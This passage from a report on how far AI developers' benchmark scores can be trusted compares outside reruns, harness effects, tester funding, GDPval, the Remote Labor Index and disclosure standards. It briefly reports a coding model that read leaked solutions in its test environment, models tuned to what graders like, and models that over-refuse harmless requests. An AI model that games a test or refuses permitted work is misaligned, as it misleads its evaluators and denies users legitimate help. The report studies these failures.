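Testers often have to guess the settings as well. Reuel and colleagues found 180 pairs of model and benchmark with scores reported by both the developer and an outsider. In their database, the developers' entries had none of the basic settings needed for a rerun, and the outsiders' entries had 16.6% of them on average. The database may miss details that a company gives only in a footnote.

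### How large the gaps are

Mai and Liang reran MMLU on 25 models. Just over half of their scores were within 1.2 points of the developers' figures, and the largest gap was 5.0 points, for Anthropic's Claude 2.1. All eight closed models scored lower in the rerun, by 3.1 points on average, while the 17 open-weight models scored about half a point higher.

That pattern could mean that developers of closed models inflated their scores, or it could reflect the extra trouble Mai and Liang had testing some of those models. Anthropic's interface rejected their standard prompt for Claude 2, and Claude 3 answered in full sentences until they told it to reply with a single letter.

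Epoch AI made a similar comparison on GPQA Diamond for eight models released between 2023 and 2025, one from each company. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and no gap was statistically significant. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. However, each comparison could detect only gaps of at least about four to six points. Seven of the published scores came from the developers, and six of those were higher than Epoch's, with an average difference of 1.1 points across the seven. The data therefore don't rule out a slight bias in the developers' favour.

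Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *dQwen3.5*, reran tests to check their testing software before comparing their own small models with four others. They compared their results with 18 published scores for the other models. The rerun scores differed from the published ones by a median of about two points, and two-thirds were lower.

Two of the gaps, both on programming tests, were above 13 points. Dream-7B fell from 57.9% to 44.5% on HumanEval. Its developers had generated the model's answers with different settings and used another program to clean them up before grading. Dream-Coder-7B fell from 75.9% to 62.4% on MBPP, but its developers had used a 378-problem version, while Xue and colleagues used 500 problems. Xue and colleagues attribute both gaps to differences like these. They did not switch to the developers' settings to confirm this, because they wanted one setup for every model.

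Gaps tend to be larger when a model works as an agent. In February 2026 the SWE-bench team tested current models on SWE-bench Verified, using the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, and the same instructions. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the results. The table below compares some of these results, and scores from two other outside testers, with the developers' own figures. Anthropic's figures come from Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, DeepSeek's from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and both scores for GPT-5.1 from gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

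| Model | Developer's score | Outside score | Outside tester | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 68% | Epoch AI | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6% | 74% | CAISI | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.4% | 75.6% | SWE-bench team | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 72.8% | SWE-bench team | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.8% | SWE-bench team | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.4% | 79% | CAISI | 2.4 |

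All the outside scores are lower than the companies' own, typically by about five points, though they cover only a handful of well-known models rather than a random sample. Outside scores also differ from each other. CAISI's score for Opus 4.6 is 3.4 points above the SWE-bench team's. Some of this variation is due to chance. *What a benchmark score actually measures*, by the testing company LayerLens, reports scores of 70.6% and 72.8% from two runs of one hosted model in the same harness.

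The usual gap is therefore one or two points on tests with short answers and around five on agentic coding, with occasional gaps above ten where the testers handled the answers differently. Reuel and colleagues, however, found 181 sets of results in which more than one organisation had reported the same measure, and the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in 51.9% of them. This threshold does not account for chance or different settings. Among all combinations of model and benchmark with more than one reporter, only 7.2% exceeded it.

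These studies cover public tests, where a company knows that anyone might check its scores. Nobody outside Cursor can rerun CursorBench, and the typical gap on public tests may not apply to benchmarks that only their maker can run.

### Reasons for a lower outside score

Some published scores are too high. The Decoder describes a small model, IQuest-Coder, that drew a lot of attention by beating much larger rivals on SWE-bench. An outside developer then found that the test environment had apparently included each project's later history, which contained the solutions, and that the model had read them. Although the test did produce the published score, that score didn't measure programming ability.

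In other cases the outsider's harness is weaker. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the tools, environment and token limits in its SWE-bench Verified setup and tested key models again. The same models scored significantly higher. Anyone who had used Epoch's earlier scores to accuse a company of exaggerating would have been at least partly wrong. CAISI warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, harness and token budget.

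The outsider can also make a simple mistake. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce official records from HELM, the Stanford project that Mai and Liang used. On one reasoning test, HELM's records for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, each with a score of zero. In the new run, the model gave answers and scored low, but above zero.

A third measurement can help show whether a company's score was inflated or an outside group ran the test differently. Google reported 71.8% on MMLU for Gemini Pro, and an outside group got 65.2%. Mai and Liang then got 70.0%, so most of the first gap probably came from the way the outside group ran the test.

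If several models run in the same harness all lose about the same number of points, the harness is the likely cause. The three Claude models in the SWE-bench team's run lost between 4.1 and 5.8 points, which fits that explanation. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 6.6 points and Opus 4.6 lost 2.4. The harness may suit Opus better, or DeepSeek's own figure may be somewhat high. CAISI's later report gives an uncertainty of 2.8 points either way for DeepSeek's score, so the data aren't enough to tell which.

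### The developers' complaint

Developers often object that outsiders' tests don't show everything a model can do. On tau-bench, in which a model serves a simulated customer, MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one that many testers use. An outsider could run every task correctly through the standard interface and still publish a score far below the model's best. OpenAI reports that using its newer interface raises scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to three points.

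CAISI has less of a stake in the matter, and its work on GLM-5.2 supports the complaint. Z.ai recommends a mathematics prompt that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. CAISI's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

But a customer who connects through the standard interface, or doesn't know about the special prompt, will get the weaker performance too. Epoch also points out that customising the harness for each model makes comparisons harder and risks tuning the harness to the test. It considers a standard harness good enough for comparing models but prefers leading products such as Claude Code for finding out how much the best models can do, so a lower score in the standard harness doesn't refute a higher one in Claude Code.

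### Who pays the outsiders and gives them access

Outside testers are rarely fully independent of the industry. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4. Google DeepMind funded the research for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), and two of the paper's five authors worked there. Epoch uses the paper's method in an index that ranks models from Google and its rivals. According to Epoch's list of the tests in the index, it also includes scores reported by developers, so it is only partly an outside measurement.

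The authors disclosed the funding and published their code, which lets others check the method. Epoch also published a 10% score for o3 on FrontierMath, which embarrassed the company that had paid for the benchmark. It reported a fault in how OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosted models, passed on the reasoning-effort setting, even though OpenRouter had sponsored the credits for Epoch's comparison of providers. These cases count against the idea that funded testers simply protect their sponsors, though they don't prove that money never influences a tester.

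Artificial Analysis has a different kind of tie to AI developers. Its cyber defence benchmark came with an alliance whose launch partners included NVIDIA and IBM, which both make AI models. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes the tests as a mix of open ones and ones contributed by partners.

Early access makes outside testers depend on developers in a subtler way. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released the model, which suggests OpenAI gave the firm access beforehand. Readers benefit from an outside score on launch day, but a firm that wants early access to the next model has a reason not to annoy the developer, which can refuse access without explanation.

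CAISI doesn't depend on AI companies for income, and it doesn't need permission to test models it can download. It has less freedom with closed models. Its capability tests used versions of American models with some safeguards turned off, which requires the developers' cooperation. CAISI also has a national interest in the results. NIST describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. That is a reason to look carefully at how it compares American models with Chinese ones.

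An outside tester's right to publish may matter more than who funds it. If a company can block unfavourable scores, the published scores are a selection, even if the tester measured them honestly. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that no single funder should be indispensable to a tester and that AI companies should hold no seats on the tester's board.

### What a successful rerun leaves unproved

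CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that a rerun can confirm a company's score without settling how the model compares with others overall. DeepSeek reported 90.1% on GPQA Diamond, and CAISI got 90%. DeepSeek's published results as a whole put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. But on CAISI's tests it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

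| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | In DeepSeek's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (visual puzzles) | 46% | 63% | No |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | No |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | 32% | 46% | No |

CAISI made two of the tests on which DeepSeek did badly, and PortBench isn't public. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's security score from only some of the tasks. But it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and the puzzles came from ARC Prize. DeepSeek's GPQA score can be correct even if its overall position depends heavily on which tests the company reported.

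A rerun can also leave an uneven comparison in place. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI pointed to ARC Prize's own assessment, which gave GPT-6 Astra 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 under special conditions. That result supported the near-perfect score in OpenAI's announcement, but the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol remained uneven because Sol's score came from a different harness. A rerun doesn't rule out memorisation either, because a model that has seen a solution in training can reproduce it for any tester who sets the same task.

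## How well scores stand for real work

Even when a score is accurate and outsiders have reproduced it, a buyer has to infer how well the model will do on tasks outside the test. There are two ways to justify that inference. The tester can define the target domain and draw tasks from it at random, as a pollster draws voters, or somebody can argue that performance on the tested tasks carries over to the untested ones.

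A few hundred correct sums are strong evidence that a pocket calculator will get other sums right, because the same circuit carries out every addition. Nobody understands language models well enough to argue this way about them, so people tend to reason from human ability. Someone who can solve a postgraduate chemistry problem can nearly always solve an undergraduate one, and employers rely on this when they read a degree certificate.

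NIST's *New Report* describes an analysis of 22 models on the science test GPQA Diamond, whose writers had labelled each question by difficulty. The labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models, and "hard undergraduate" questions were typically about as difficult as "expert" ones. NIST adds that the labels may be wrong for people too. Either way, a model's success on "expert" questions doesn't guarantee success on the supposedly easier ones.

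### Accuracy on a fixed test and beyond it

NIST's statistical guide AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that testers often report as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included.

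Suppose a model always gets the same 80 questions right and the same 20 wrong on a 100-question test. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty. But another 100 questions from the same source might include 15 that it can't answer, or 25. As an estimate of generalized accuracy, the 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

Most models are less consistent than that. Let B be the variance in the model's chance of success from one question to another, and W the average variance between attempts at the same question. With n questions and k attempts at each, the variance of the measured score is

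W / (nk) for benchmark accuracy, and

B / n + W / (nk) for generalized accuracy.

For a model that scores 80% on 100 questions, B might be 0.10 and W 0.06.

| 95% margin of error | One attempt per question | Ten attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±4.8 points | ±1.5 points |
| Generalized accuracy | ±7.8 points | ±6.4 points |

Testing a model more times on the same questions makes its score on those questions very precise, but does little to improve the estimate of how it would do on similar questions in general. That estimate needs more questions. One model can therefore be significantly better than another on a benchmark without being significantly better on similar questions, and NIST found pairs of models for which this may be true. A company needs less evidence to claim that its model won on a particular set of 100 questions than to claim that its model is better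 at science.

Keller and colleagues also recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. It gives narrower margins of error but requires extra assumptions, some of which the tester can check. It also separates variation between questions (B) from variation between repeated attempts at the same question (W). In a reasoning benchmark, models averaged about 83% on two groups of tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about spotting invalid logic. They tended to get a given table question right every time or wrong every time, but their results on a given logic question were more likely to change from one attempt to the next.

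A margin of error applies only to questions like those in the benchmark. The hypothetical support agent that solves 95% of routine cases would still solve only 77% of the whole workload, however well its maker calculated the margin.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more serious attempts to build a test from a stated domain of work. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. In each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total pay in which at least 60% of the work is digital. To measure that share, they used GPT-4o to sort tasks from a government list of occupational tasks. This produced 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and concierges, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

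Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task is a request, usually with reference files, for a finished product such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a care plan. Each went through about five rounds of human review. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and reported results for those.

Experts from the relevant occupation graded each model by comparing its work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess anyway, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

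In September 2025, the graders judged 47.6% of the work by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to be as good as the professional's or better, the highest rate of any model. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its own benchmark with a rival in first place. By April 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, the ranking had changed.

| Model | Work rated as good as an expert's or better |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
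| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

GPT-5.5 Pro scored lower than the ordinary GPT-5.5, which suggests that gaps of two or three points on 220 tasks don't mean much.

OpenAI has since moved away from this measure in its launch tables. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, gives results on GDPval-AA, a version from Artificial Analysis that rates models on a chess-style scale. GPT-5.6 Sol got 1,748 and GPT-5.5 got 1,494. On the usual chess scale, that gap means Sol's work would beat GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time, but the ratings don't show how either model compares with a professional. The results OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September include neither version.

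GDPval comes closer to proper sampling than most benchmarks, because anyone can inspect the rule that selected the occupations. But experts chose which tasks to write, rather than drawing them at random from a normal week's work. The 220 public tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks on the government's list, or 14%, although they cover 63% of its broader work activities. A plain average over the public tasks also gives concierges the same weight as software developers, so the headline figure is not weighted by economic output, despite the benchmark's name.

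OpenAI openly states GDPval's other limits. The tasks exclude physical work and work that depends on private data, specialised company software, unwritten know-how or talking to people. Each task is a single request with no second draft. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. GDPval doesn't test that decision, because each task already specifies what to produce.

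Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this help matters by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Models also won less often on tasks that take people longer. Graders did consider 89% of the original requests about as clear as they would expect in real work, which supports the design.

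### What a win rate means for time and risk

OpenAI wrote that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, but added that this left out human oversight. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what happens if a professional lets the model try once, checks the result, and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × human's time.

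A professional took 404 minutes on average to do a task, and checking the model's work took 109. GPT-5 needed only four or five minutes and had a win rate of 39%. If a professional redoes the tasks it doesn't win, the average total is about 360 minutes. The work gets done 1.12 times as fast, compared with 90 times if nobody checks anything. Using GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, was slower than working without a model. The break-even win rate is about 28%. At GPT-5.5's 84.9%, the work would get done about 2.3 times as fast if a tie is good enough and checking still takes 109 minutes, which is a large gain for an employer but far less than a hundredfold.

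Every loss also counts the same in the win rate. When other experts reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost, they most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If GPT-5 lost 61% of the time, roughly 18% of all its work was unfit for use and nearly 2% was dangerous. A rate of bad mistakes that is tolerable in routine office work could be unacceptable in a hospital, and the time calculation doesn't include the consequences of a serious mistake.

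Some of the gains may be specific to the test. A prompt that made GPT-5 check its files for layout faults raised its win rate by five points, and OpenAI also improved results by training an experimental version of the model. Customers benefit from tidier slides too, but a model that learns what GDPval's graders like could improve more on GDPval than at real office work.

### The Remote Labor Index

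A second test of paid work had very different results at about the same time. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, consists of 240 complete freelance projects, each with a client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's delivered work. Many involve design, video, architecture, audio or computer games. Human evaluators compare the AI agent's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

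GPT-5 took both tests, so a difference between models can't explain the gap.

| | GDPval, public tasks | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One product for one request | A whole commissioned project |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Grader's question | Is it as good as the expert's? | Would a client accept it? |
| GPT-5's result in 2025 | 39% | 1.7% |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use different scales. If an equally skilled second professional took GDPval, graders would prefer their work about half the time, so a score near 50% means rough parity with experts. A competent freelancer should score close to 100% on the Remote Labor Index, because clients normally accept the work they ordered. The gap between 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index is therefore smaller than it looks, though still wide.

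Project length also explains part of the gap between benchmark scores and real work. A finished animation needs a script, models, movement, sound and a file that opens, and one bad part can spoil the whole. If a project has ten parts and an agent has an independent 70% chance of doing each acceptably, all ten will be acceptable only 2.8% of the time. The agent may do most of the work well and still deliver almost nothing that a client would pay for. Differences in the kind of work also contribute, since models in 2025 were much better at documents than at three-dimensional design.

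GDPval measures how often experts rate a model's answer to a well-specified office task as equal to a colleague's. It doesn't show that the model can do the same percentage of anyone's job. The Remote Labor Index estimates how often an agent could complete a freelance project from brief to delivery without help. A freelancer who uses a low-scoring agent for parts of a project could still make large savings. The 2.5% result also doesn't measure the best agents in late 2026, which are several generations newer.

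Newer tests disagree just as much, so in November 2026 people can cite a recent score to argue either that AI can do professional work or that it can't. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a top score of 75.5% on APEX-Agents, a test of long tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12% on their own benchmark, which covers 11 fields, including finance and law. Its 206 tasks come from 14 specialist partners, according to SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*.

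Kan and colleagues also think OpenAI was wrong to select occupations by their share of the economy, because they expect most of AI's early revenue to come from a few fields where a better model is worth a lot of money, such as chip design and cybersecurity. That is a good reason to build GDPx for investors or people tracking the most advanced models. A labour ministry worried about clerks and estate agents would learn more from GDPval, since GDPx deliberately omits government and real estate.

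### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Programming allows a more direct check, because project maintainers regularly decide whether to accept new code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared their decisions with the results of automated tests.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the tests on 38% of them. METR then reviewed the code by hand and found none that a maintainer could accept as it was, even when it passed. Typical problems were missing tests, poor documentation and formatting that broke the project's rules. METR estimated that a developer would need another 20 to 30 minutes to fix code that passed, about a third of the time a person would need for the whole task. The result is suggestive at best, because the study covered only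 one model and 18 tasks.

A larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in March 2026. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 solutions by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests.

Because maintainers' judgments vary, METR also showed them human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those. METR's figure of about half adjusts for this, since a raw acceptance rate would understate the models' performance. After the same adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the score from automatic tests.

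METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from the maintainer and revises. A line of instructions might also fix many of the faults. But a team that reads "80% on SWE-bench Verified" and plans to accept four in five fixes without further work will be disappointed. The study covers only three projects, and its models are now at least a year old, so it can't be used to calculate how much to lower current scores.

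### The robot on the Mercedes-Benz lines

In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept covering one kind of job at one manufacturer, but because it took place on real production lines, it is better evidence about factories than a laboratory trial would be.

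Before applying it to factory work in general, one would need to know:

- whether a success is one part in the right place or a complete box of parts
- how many attempts there were, over how many hours
- which parts the robot handled, and whether anyone left out awkward ones
- whether a person stepped in, and whether those attempts count as successes
- how fast the robot worked compared with the people who normally do the job
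- what a failure costs, from a second try to a damaged part or a stopped line

A robot's 96% success rate means different things depending on whether it is measured per part or per box. If it is per part and a box holds ten parts, the robot packs about 66% of boxes without an error. If it is per box, the robot rarely drops a part. The number of attempts also matters. With 48 successes in 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 99%, while with 4,800 in 5,000 it would be between 95.4% and 96.5%.

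Even complete answers would leave most factory work untested. Fitting a cable inside a door takes different skills from packing, and a good result on one gives no particular reason to expect a good result on the other.

### Do tests of the same ability agree?

When researchers have no real work to compare a test with, they can at least check it against other tests.

Desai and colleagues examined 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. On the capability benchmarks, scores often agreed as closely between tests of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, as between tests of the same ability. Summarisation was the only ability whose scores were distinct from the others.

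Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked models differently. Among tests of bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, many pairs of model rankings had correlations that were near zero or negative. Tests of different biases within one benchmark, such as gender and race in BBQ, agreed more than tests of gender bias from different benchmarks. A company that reports a good result on one bias test has therefore shown little about how its model would do on another.

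The method can detect when two tests measure different abilities. Over-refusal tests measure whether a model turns down harmless requests. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Desai and colleagues compared how well they could predict individual answers using one shared ability for both tests or a separate ability for each. Using separate abilities improved the predictions about five times as much for refusal and over-refusal as for reasoning and knowledge.

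Desai and colleagues note that "bias" may cover several things that have little to do with each other, so weak agreement doesn't prove that a safety test is bad. Reasoning and knowledge tests can agree strongly without measuring the same thing, because models with more training tend to be better at both. The study did not remove the effect of this general ability before comparing the tests. It also left out tests with several rounds of interaction and tests that need human graders, so it can't show whether scores on a short quiz match performance over a week of office work.

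### The case for a general ability

The same correlations also support the more optimistic view that even a narrow test, however artificial its questions, may be an easy way to estimate a model's overall ability.

Ho and colleagues make the best statistical case for this. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that a single number, C, describes each model's capability. A benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is

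score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. This simple formula accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The capability number also accounted for 85% of the variation, on a logarithmic scale, in METR's estimates of how long a task models can complete, which were not among the 38 benchmarks.

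The formula also shows how two tests can rank all models in the same order and still report very different percentages. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability is 1.1 above one test's difficulty scores 75% on that test and 12% on another that is 3.1 units harder. Neither percentage measures the share of real work the model can do. The gap between APEX-Agents and GDPx is therefore consistent with a general ability, but it does mean that a strong correlation can't turn a score into a success rate at work.

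Individual benchmarks are less reliable measures than the combined score. When Ho and colleagues tried to predict METR's estimates from one benchmark at a time, the typical benchmark explained 62% of the variation. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average, although METR's tasks are largely about software. It was also one of the clearest exceptions to the general formula that predicts a model's scores from its overall capability. Companies seem to train their models for different strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower, while on GeoBench, a test involving images, Google's models did better than predicted and several of Anthropic's did worse.

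*Beyond Scores* (2026) estimates a model's fine-grained abilities from one mathematics benchmark and uses them to predict which questions the model will get right on another. Given one question the model gets right and one it gets wrong, the method correctly identifies which is which 77% to 86% of the time, depending on the pair of benchmarks. An estimate of a single overall ability gives every new question the same chance of being answered correctly, so it does no better than a coin toss. This is good evidence that performance carries over from one mathematics test to another, but two mathematics tests are much more alike than mathematics and legal work.

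The general-ability view has most trouble where buyers need it most, in choosing between the leading models. Correlations look strong when the sample runs from old, weak models to new, strong ones. If two measures have a correlation of r across all models, and the scores of the leading group vary only u times as much, the correlation within that group is about

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.9 with real work across all models (r = 0.9), the correlation falls to 0.38 among models whose scores are only a fifth as spread out (u = 0.2). Such a narrow spread is realistic. In Ho and colleagues' estimates, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, while Claude 2.0 and GPT-5 were 1.25 apart. A benchmark can therefore be excellent for judging whether this year's models beat those of two years ago but still be a poor guide to which of this year's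 models to buy.

Customer spending would test the view better than more benchmarks would. On December 2, 2026, Newsroom America summarised research in which OpenAI linked benchmark gains to faster growth in business use. Weekly requests per active business user to its most advanced models rose 3.5-fold between April and November. Businesses presumably wouldn't keep sending requests to a model that didn't help them. But OpenAI is studying its own customers, and businesses also read benchmark scores when they choose a model, so higher scores could raise use even if the work got no better.

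General rankings already hide important differences between the top models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall among the November models but did badly at software engineering. A company that chose a programming agent by overall score could easily have bought the wrong one, even though the score was accurate.

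## Disclosure standards, audits and legal duties

No single rule covers every choice a company makes between writing a test and announcing a score. Publishing the test settings doesn't fix a benchmark made up of easy cases, and an audit of the tasks won't reveal that a company ran 20 benchmarks and published five.

| What the company chooses | What could constrain the choice |
|---|---|
| Tasks and grading | An audit, published with the score |
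| Who sees the questions | Held-out questions in a third party's hands |
| Test conditions | Full disclosure, or the same conditions for everyone |
| Which variants and results to publish | Registration before the test, and limits on private variants |
| What the headline claims | Reporting standards and advertising law |

Most of these remedies are new to AI, so some of the best evidence about them comes from other fields.

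### NIST's draft practices

In January 2026, NIST released draft guidance, AI 800-2, that sets out voluntary practices for choosing a test's objective and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is mainly for the technical staff who run tests.

According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends that evaluators write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, then state whether each benchmark measures that ability directly or is only a proxy for it. It also recommends that they report a confidence interval or standard error with each score and avoid stretching a result beyond the test's intended scope. Under that last recommendation, a company could write that its model fixed 80% of 500 problems from 12 Python projects, but not that the model can do 80% of software engineering.

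The draft also suggests publishing results for individual tasks as well as the average. These would let outsiders recalculate old scores after an audit finds faulty tasks. It lists the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives an example of what transcripts can add. It reports using an AI model to check transcripts from a customer-service benchmark for broken rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model tested, a pattern the accuracy scores did not show.

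The Princeton researchers also think the draft pays too little attention to reliability. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability barely improved. An agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks is easier to manage than one that fails a different 30% each day, because a business can assign those tasks to its staff. The researchers run every task five times to distinguish these two kinds of failure, and they want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement.

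A network of government testing bodies published similar guidance in July 2026. The guidance explains how to record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* from Australia's Department of Industry. But the guidance itself (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes building new tests and interpreting results, the two areas where a first-party benchmark most needs rules. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from Canada's industry department, ISED, addresses some of what the guidance leaves out. It asks evaluators to state which uses a result applies to and to disclose their relationship with the model's developer.

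NIST can't require companies to follow its draft, but large customers could. NIST lists an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support AI evaluation during federal procurement. A company that would ignore a voluntary standard may still follow it to win a contract.

### STREAM and three model reports

STREAM is a more detailed checklist for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then settled the disagreements and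 invited the companies' safety teams to object.

The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so each company could improve a good deal by copying the others. None of the reports met the other seven. No company printed a sample question, fully described how it tried to get the best performance from its model, or stated what result would have changed its conclusion.

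A missing explanation can change what readers conclude from a score. In OpenAI's o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one correct option. A reader could conclude that o3 was no better at laboratory troubleshooting. The test's makers later ran both models on a harder version, which requires selecting every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and the makers had not yet published their recommended method, but OpenAI did not warn readers that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

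The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. They point out that their comparison is flawed because the experts took the harder version of the virology test and Gemini took the easier one.

The study can't show whether STREAM improves reporting, because all three reports came out before the checklist did. McCaslin also led the work on STREAM, and the researchers picked reports that were already among the most detailed. A company could meet every criterion and still describe a poor test, though its readers would have a better chance of noticing the problem.

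Companies may not rely on published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said they based these decisions on deliberate attacks, user logs and user feedback instead. Five interviews can't establish how common this is. Where it is true, a company could report its benchmark results fully and accurately but leave out the evidence behind its decision to release the model.

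### The fall in the Transparency Index

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, their models and the use of their products. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the 2025 edition also added indicators and made several old ones harder to meet. A company that disclosed the same facts in both years could have lost points, so the lower average doesn't by itself show that companies became less open.

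The set of companies changed too. Four of the 13 were new to the index, and they scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 50.

Some of the decline is probably real. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower, with Mistral losing 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. The other two, Writer and IBM, improved. IBM's 95 was the highest score in the index's history, so a company can still score well under the stricter indicators.

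Participation is better evidence than the average, because changing the indicators affects it less directly. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to prepare a transparency report in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Companies' willingness to disclose voluntarily seems to have dropped just as more people began to rely on their scores.

### Audit trails

Ganhotra proposes a rule for coding benchmarks, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would publish the following with it:

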